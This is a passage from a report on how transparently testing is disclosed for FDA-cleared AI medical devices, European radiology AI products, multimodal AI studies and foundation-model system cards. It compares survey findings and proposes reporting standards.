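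A device can lack a clinical study for legitimate reasons. About 97 percent of the 903 devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require tests on patients. A plain statement that there was no clinical study also helps buyers, because they then know that no claim about the device can rest on one.

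Of the 505 devices with a study, 28.7 percent had information on sex subgroups and 23.2 percent on age subgroups, or 16 and 13 percent of all 903 devices. For about half of the studies, the summary didn't specify whether the manufacturer had used existing records or followed new patients.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of 691 devices authorised by July 2023. They found a sample size for 46.7 percent of the devices, the number of test sites for 18.4 percent and demographic characteristics for 4.5 percent. Where manufacturers gave these numbers, the median test had 300 patients and the median number of sites was four.

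Tests of this size can't support detailed claims about subgroups. Suppose half of the 300 patients have the disease and the product detects it in 90 percent of them. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If one patient in ten belongs to a particular ethnic group, the test includes only about 15 members of that group who have the disease, and the margin for them is about 15 points. Many manufacturers therefore couldn't show that their product works equally well for a small group even if they published all their results.

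*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (Mehta et al., 2025) scored 1,012 summaries on 17 categories of information about how the manufacturer developed the model and how well it performed. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and over half had no reported performance figures. A total score doesn't show a buyer which items are missing, though. Two manufacturers could earn the same total, one by describing the model's design and the other by describing the patients in its test, but only the second would have disclosed anything about the tested domain.

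*Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, a review of 1,016 devices by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, has the same problem. It counts a device as having specific information about the algorithm if the device's summary mentions a term such as "deep learning", and 55.8 percent of devices meet that standard. A radiologist can't infer from such a term whether the product works on their hospital's scanner.

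Smaller surveys covered more relevant details. AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* describes a study of 151 imaging algorithms that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2021. Only 5.3 percent of the algorithms had information on the machines that produced the test images, and only 4 percent had information on the participants' demographics. HMP Global Learning Network reports on a review of 24 devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, most of which measure the volume of parts of the brain. The researchers searched FDA summaries and journal articles but found no information on training or validation data for 12 of the devices.

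### Different counts of the same devices

The FDA's list is cumulative, so these surveys mostly cover the same devices. Nearly all of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues studied should be among the 903 in the later survey, and those 903 make up most of the 1,012. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be. Despite this overlap, their results for patient information look very different.

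Two more sources help explain why. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023, nearly the same set that Lin and colleagues used. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers only the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The table gives shares as percentages of the devices in each survey.

| Survey | Devices | Information sought | Share with it |
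|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | Demographic characteristics | 4.5% |
| Review cited in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* | 692, to 2023 | Any demographic data | 22.1% |
| | | Race or ethnicity | 3.6% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | Sex subgroups in a clinical study | 16.1% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* | 168, from 2024 only | Sex, race or ethnicity | 45.8% |
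| | | Race or ethnicity | 15.5% |

The first two surveys differ almost fivefold, although they cover nearly the same devices. Lin and colleagues probably counted only summaries that included race or ethnicity, because they give the share of minority participants for all 31 devices that they counted as reporting demographics. If so, their 4.5 percent is close to the other review's 3.6 percent. They can't have counted sex alone as a demographic characteristic, because they found 49 devices with performance figures separated by sex. Quoting their finding as "95.5 percent of devices have no information about the patients" therefore overstates the problem.

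Researchers also classified the same studies differently. Lin and colleagues found 305 devices whose summaries showed whether the data were retrospective or prospective. Windecker and colleagues found only 246, although their longer list of devices should include nearly all of those 305. The difference may be because Windecker and colleagues recorded this information only for studies they considered clinical.

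The surveys' percentages are also hard to compare because their denominators differ. Windecker and colleagues found sensitivity reported for 36.2 percent of devices and Lin and colleagues for 24.0 percent, but the first figure is a share of only the 505 devices with a clinical study. As a share of all 903 devices, it is 20 percent.

The surveys' methods differ too much for comparisons between them to establish whether disclosure is improving. Comparisons within a survey are more reliable and suggest a modest improvement. Lin and colleagues found that the share of devices with an assessment of bias between groups of patients rose from 2.5 percent before 2021 to 19.3 percent afterwards. Mehta and colleagues found that scores rose by 0.88 points after the FDA issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021. However, the share of devices with published results of a safety assessment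 fell from 36.8 to 13.4 percent.

### What the regulator may have seen

The main limit of all these surveys is that they measure only how much of a device's testing is public. A figure missing from a public summary may still have been in the manufacturer's application. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that researchers often confuse how much of the testing is public with how rigorously the manufacturer tested the device.

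The title of a recent census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the risk of treating missing public evidence as missing testing. The researchers linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, three of which measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. But they found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial without such a link. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 devices with prospective or randomised studies on a shorter list. The text of the census is more careful than its title and acknowledges that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight.

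The findings on the 34 trials are more reliable. Nine reported subgroup analyses, including five by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity. None reported results by language, and 23 took place only in the United States.

A hospital may find some of the missing information in a device's labelling, which includes its instructions for use. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) says that labelling typically includes a summary of the tests done before authorisation. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues work at the FDA but don't speak for it. The surveys cover public summaries, so they can't rule out that a manufacturer would give a full answer to a buyer who asked.

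For some products, the regulator probably hasn't seen the evidence either. Delfino and colleagues explain that many imaging devices enter the market for very general purposes, such as whole-body imaging. Manufacturers usually support these applications with laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality rather than results for particular diagnoses. The FDA considers it too burdensome to require a clinical study for every possible use.

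In an experiment they cite, radiologists rated AI-processed low-dose CT scans slightly higher for quality than ordinary scans, at 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5, but found only 136 of 161 liver tumours on the processed scans, compared with 159 on the ordinary ones. The lower dose may have caused some or all of this drop, because the experiment changed the dose and the processing together. Either way, a good rating for image quality did not support a claim about finding tumours. A manufacturer with permission to sell a device for whole-body imaging shouldn't present that permission as proof that the device works for each diagnosis.

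The FDA has proposed better disclosure in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the 67-page draft covers the whole life of a product. Enzai's *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists labelling and the public summary among the draft's subjects. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe the data used to develop and test a model, and it includes a sample model card.

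In an agenda, the FDA puts the final version on its "B-list" of documents it intends to publish as resources permit. Manufacturers don't have to follow a draft, and even final guidance would only be a recommendation. It could still have a large effect, since companies that want a quick authorisation tend to give the agency what it recommends.

### Fourteen products in Europe

European buyers have less to read because Europe has no public collection of summaries like the FDA's. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, therefore searched company websites, scientific articles and the European device database for information on 14 radiology products sold in Europe and classed as medium-to-high risk. They scored each product on 55 questions, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. Scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 percent, with a median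 of 29.1 percent.

| Information at least partly public | Products, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Type of input | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Medical settings where the product does or doesn't apply | 6 |
| Locations that supplied training data | 5 |
| Performance across demographic groups | 5 |
| Performance compared between sites | 4 |
| Warnings about particular demographic groups | 4 |
| Machines that produced the training data | 2 |

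Companies published performance figures much more often than they described where those figures apply. Ten of the 14 products had results, but a buyer could compare performance between sites for only four. The European database added little, since it listed only four of the products and had no information on how the companies developed or tested them.

Fehr and colleagues spent at most ten minutes on each company's website and used only open-access articles with a co-author from the company, so their method would miss an independent evaluation like the one at Emory. One researcher also assigned all the scores. These choices make the results a fair measure of what a busy buyer could find from the company itself, but not of all the available evidence. An older survey of 100 European products, cited in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, found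 peer-reviewed evidence of performance for only 36.

### Claims in research papers

Researchers have more space than manufacturers to describe their tests, but they often claim more than they tested. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) reviewed 177 studies of multimodal models, which combine different types of medical data, such as a scan and blood tests. Each study compared its model with a simpler one that used only part of the data. The typical claim is that the extra data improve predictions, and the median gain in AUC was 0.042.

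To show that this gain carries over to other hospitals, researchers have to test both models there. Suppose the combined model has an AUC of 0.84 at the original hospital and the simpler one has 0.80, but both score 0.79 at a second hospital. Testing only the combined model would show a small drop and miss that its advantage has disappeared. The second hospital would then be paying for scans that add nothing.

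Only 44 of the 177 studies tested both models on data from a different site, population or setting. These were 23 of the 81 studies from an earlier review and 21 of the 96 that Feng sampled from more recent publications. Studies with this external validation reported gains about as large as those in the other studies. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't compare a model's gain where it was developed with its gain elsewhere.

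The researchers' claims depended very little on whether they had validated their model externally. After weighting the sample, Feng found claims that went beyond predictive performance in 91.2 percent of the studies with external validation and 85.9 percent of those without. With so few studies, chance could easily explain the difference. Claims that a model would improve care were more common with external validation (24.0 percent) than without it (8.7 percent). But testing a model on another hospital's records doesn't show that patients there would do better if it were used. None of the 177 studies had evaluated its model prospectively.

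Most of the claims were cautious. About three-quarters of the studies fall into Feng's middle category, "potential clinical usefulness", which includes statements that a model may or could support doctors' decisions. Like the vague warnings in many model cards, such statements are hard to test, even though they aren't false. Feng suggests that journals ask authors to name the level of evidence behind a claim of usefulness. A short phrase such as "tested on past records from one hospital" would prevent most misunderstandings.

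A gain also depends on which model researchers use for comparison. In 78 studies that had built a separate model for every type of data, the average gain over the best of those models was 0.046. Without that best model in the comparison, the average gain would have been 0.108. A report should therefore state which alternatives were tested and where.

### Reports on general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models describe their tests in system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages. Even in a long card, a reader may not be able to find the tested domain, let alone the training distribution. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

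Some of the fall in the average score may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and companies. Developers disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. Without knowing the training data or the actual uses, a reader can't judge how far apart they are.

Without access to the training data, outsiders also can't measure how many test questions it contained. Suppose 10 percent of an exam's questions were in the training data, and a model answers 95 percent of those correctly but only 70 percent of the rest. Its overall score is 72.5 percent. If the developer reported the overlap, readers could see that 70 percent is the better estimate of how the model would do on new questions.

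Few developers report how much a model's training data overlaps with its test data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 developers and found that nine had published enough for others to determine the overlap. Five published their method and statistics, and four released their training data. Three more supplied information after the researchers contacted them. Reporting overlap is feasible, since OpenAI searched for duplicates when it introduced CLIP in 2021. However, low overlap doesn't show that the test resembles a customer's work.

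Reports of language coverage need similar care. For its December 2024 o1 system card, OpenAI had the MMLU exam professionally translated into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The translated exam is good evidence about whether a model can answer the same questions in another language. But it still includes American law and history, so a high score in Yoruba wouldn't show that the model can answer a Nigerian lawyer's questions about Nigerian law.

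An exam for doctors tests medical knowledge under exam conditions, while a patient using the model may describe symptoms vaguely and leave out the most important one. Besides listing the languages and subjects tested, a system card should therefore state who wrote the test prompts and whether those writers resemble the people who will use the model.

### What a report should state

Medicine already has reporting standards that cover most of what a reader needs. TRIPOD+AI (2024) applies to studies of clinical prediction models, STARD (2015) to studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CONSORT-AI (2020) to randomised trials of AI. They require a clear account of the test performed, even if that test was narrow. Developers in other fields could adapt them by replacing hospitals and patients with, for example, law firms and their documents. The last row of the table comes from the proposal by Zhang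 and colleagues.

| A report should state | Source | What the reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Where, when and from whom the test data came | STARD, TRIPOD+AI | Whether the test included a setting like their own |
| How the test data differ from the training data | TRIPOD+AI | Whether the test was in-domain or cross-domain |
| How severe the cases were, and what other conditions the healthy group had | STARD | Whether the case mix made the test easy |
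| The decision threshold, and whether the developer set it in advance | STARD | Whether to expect the same errors in use |
| Results for important groups, with margins of error | TRIPOD+AI | Which groups the evidence covers |
| The version tested | CONSORT-AI | Whether the results apply to the product on sale |
| The overlap between training data and public test data | Zhang and colleagues | How much of the score may come from memorisation |
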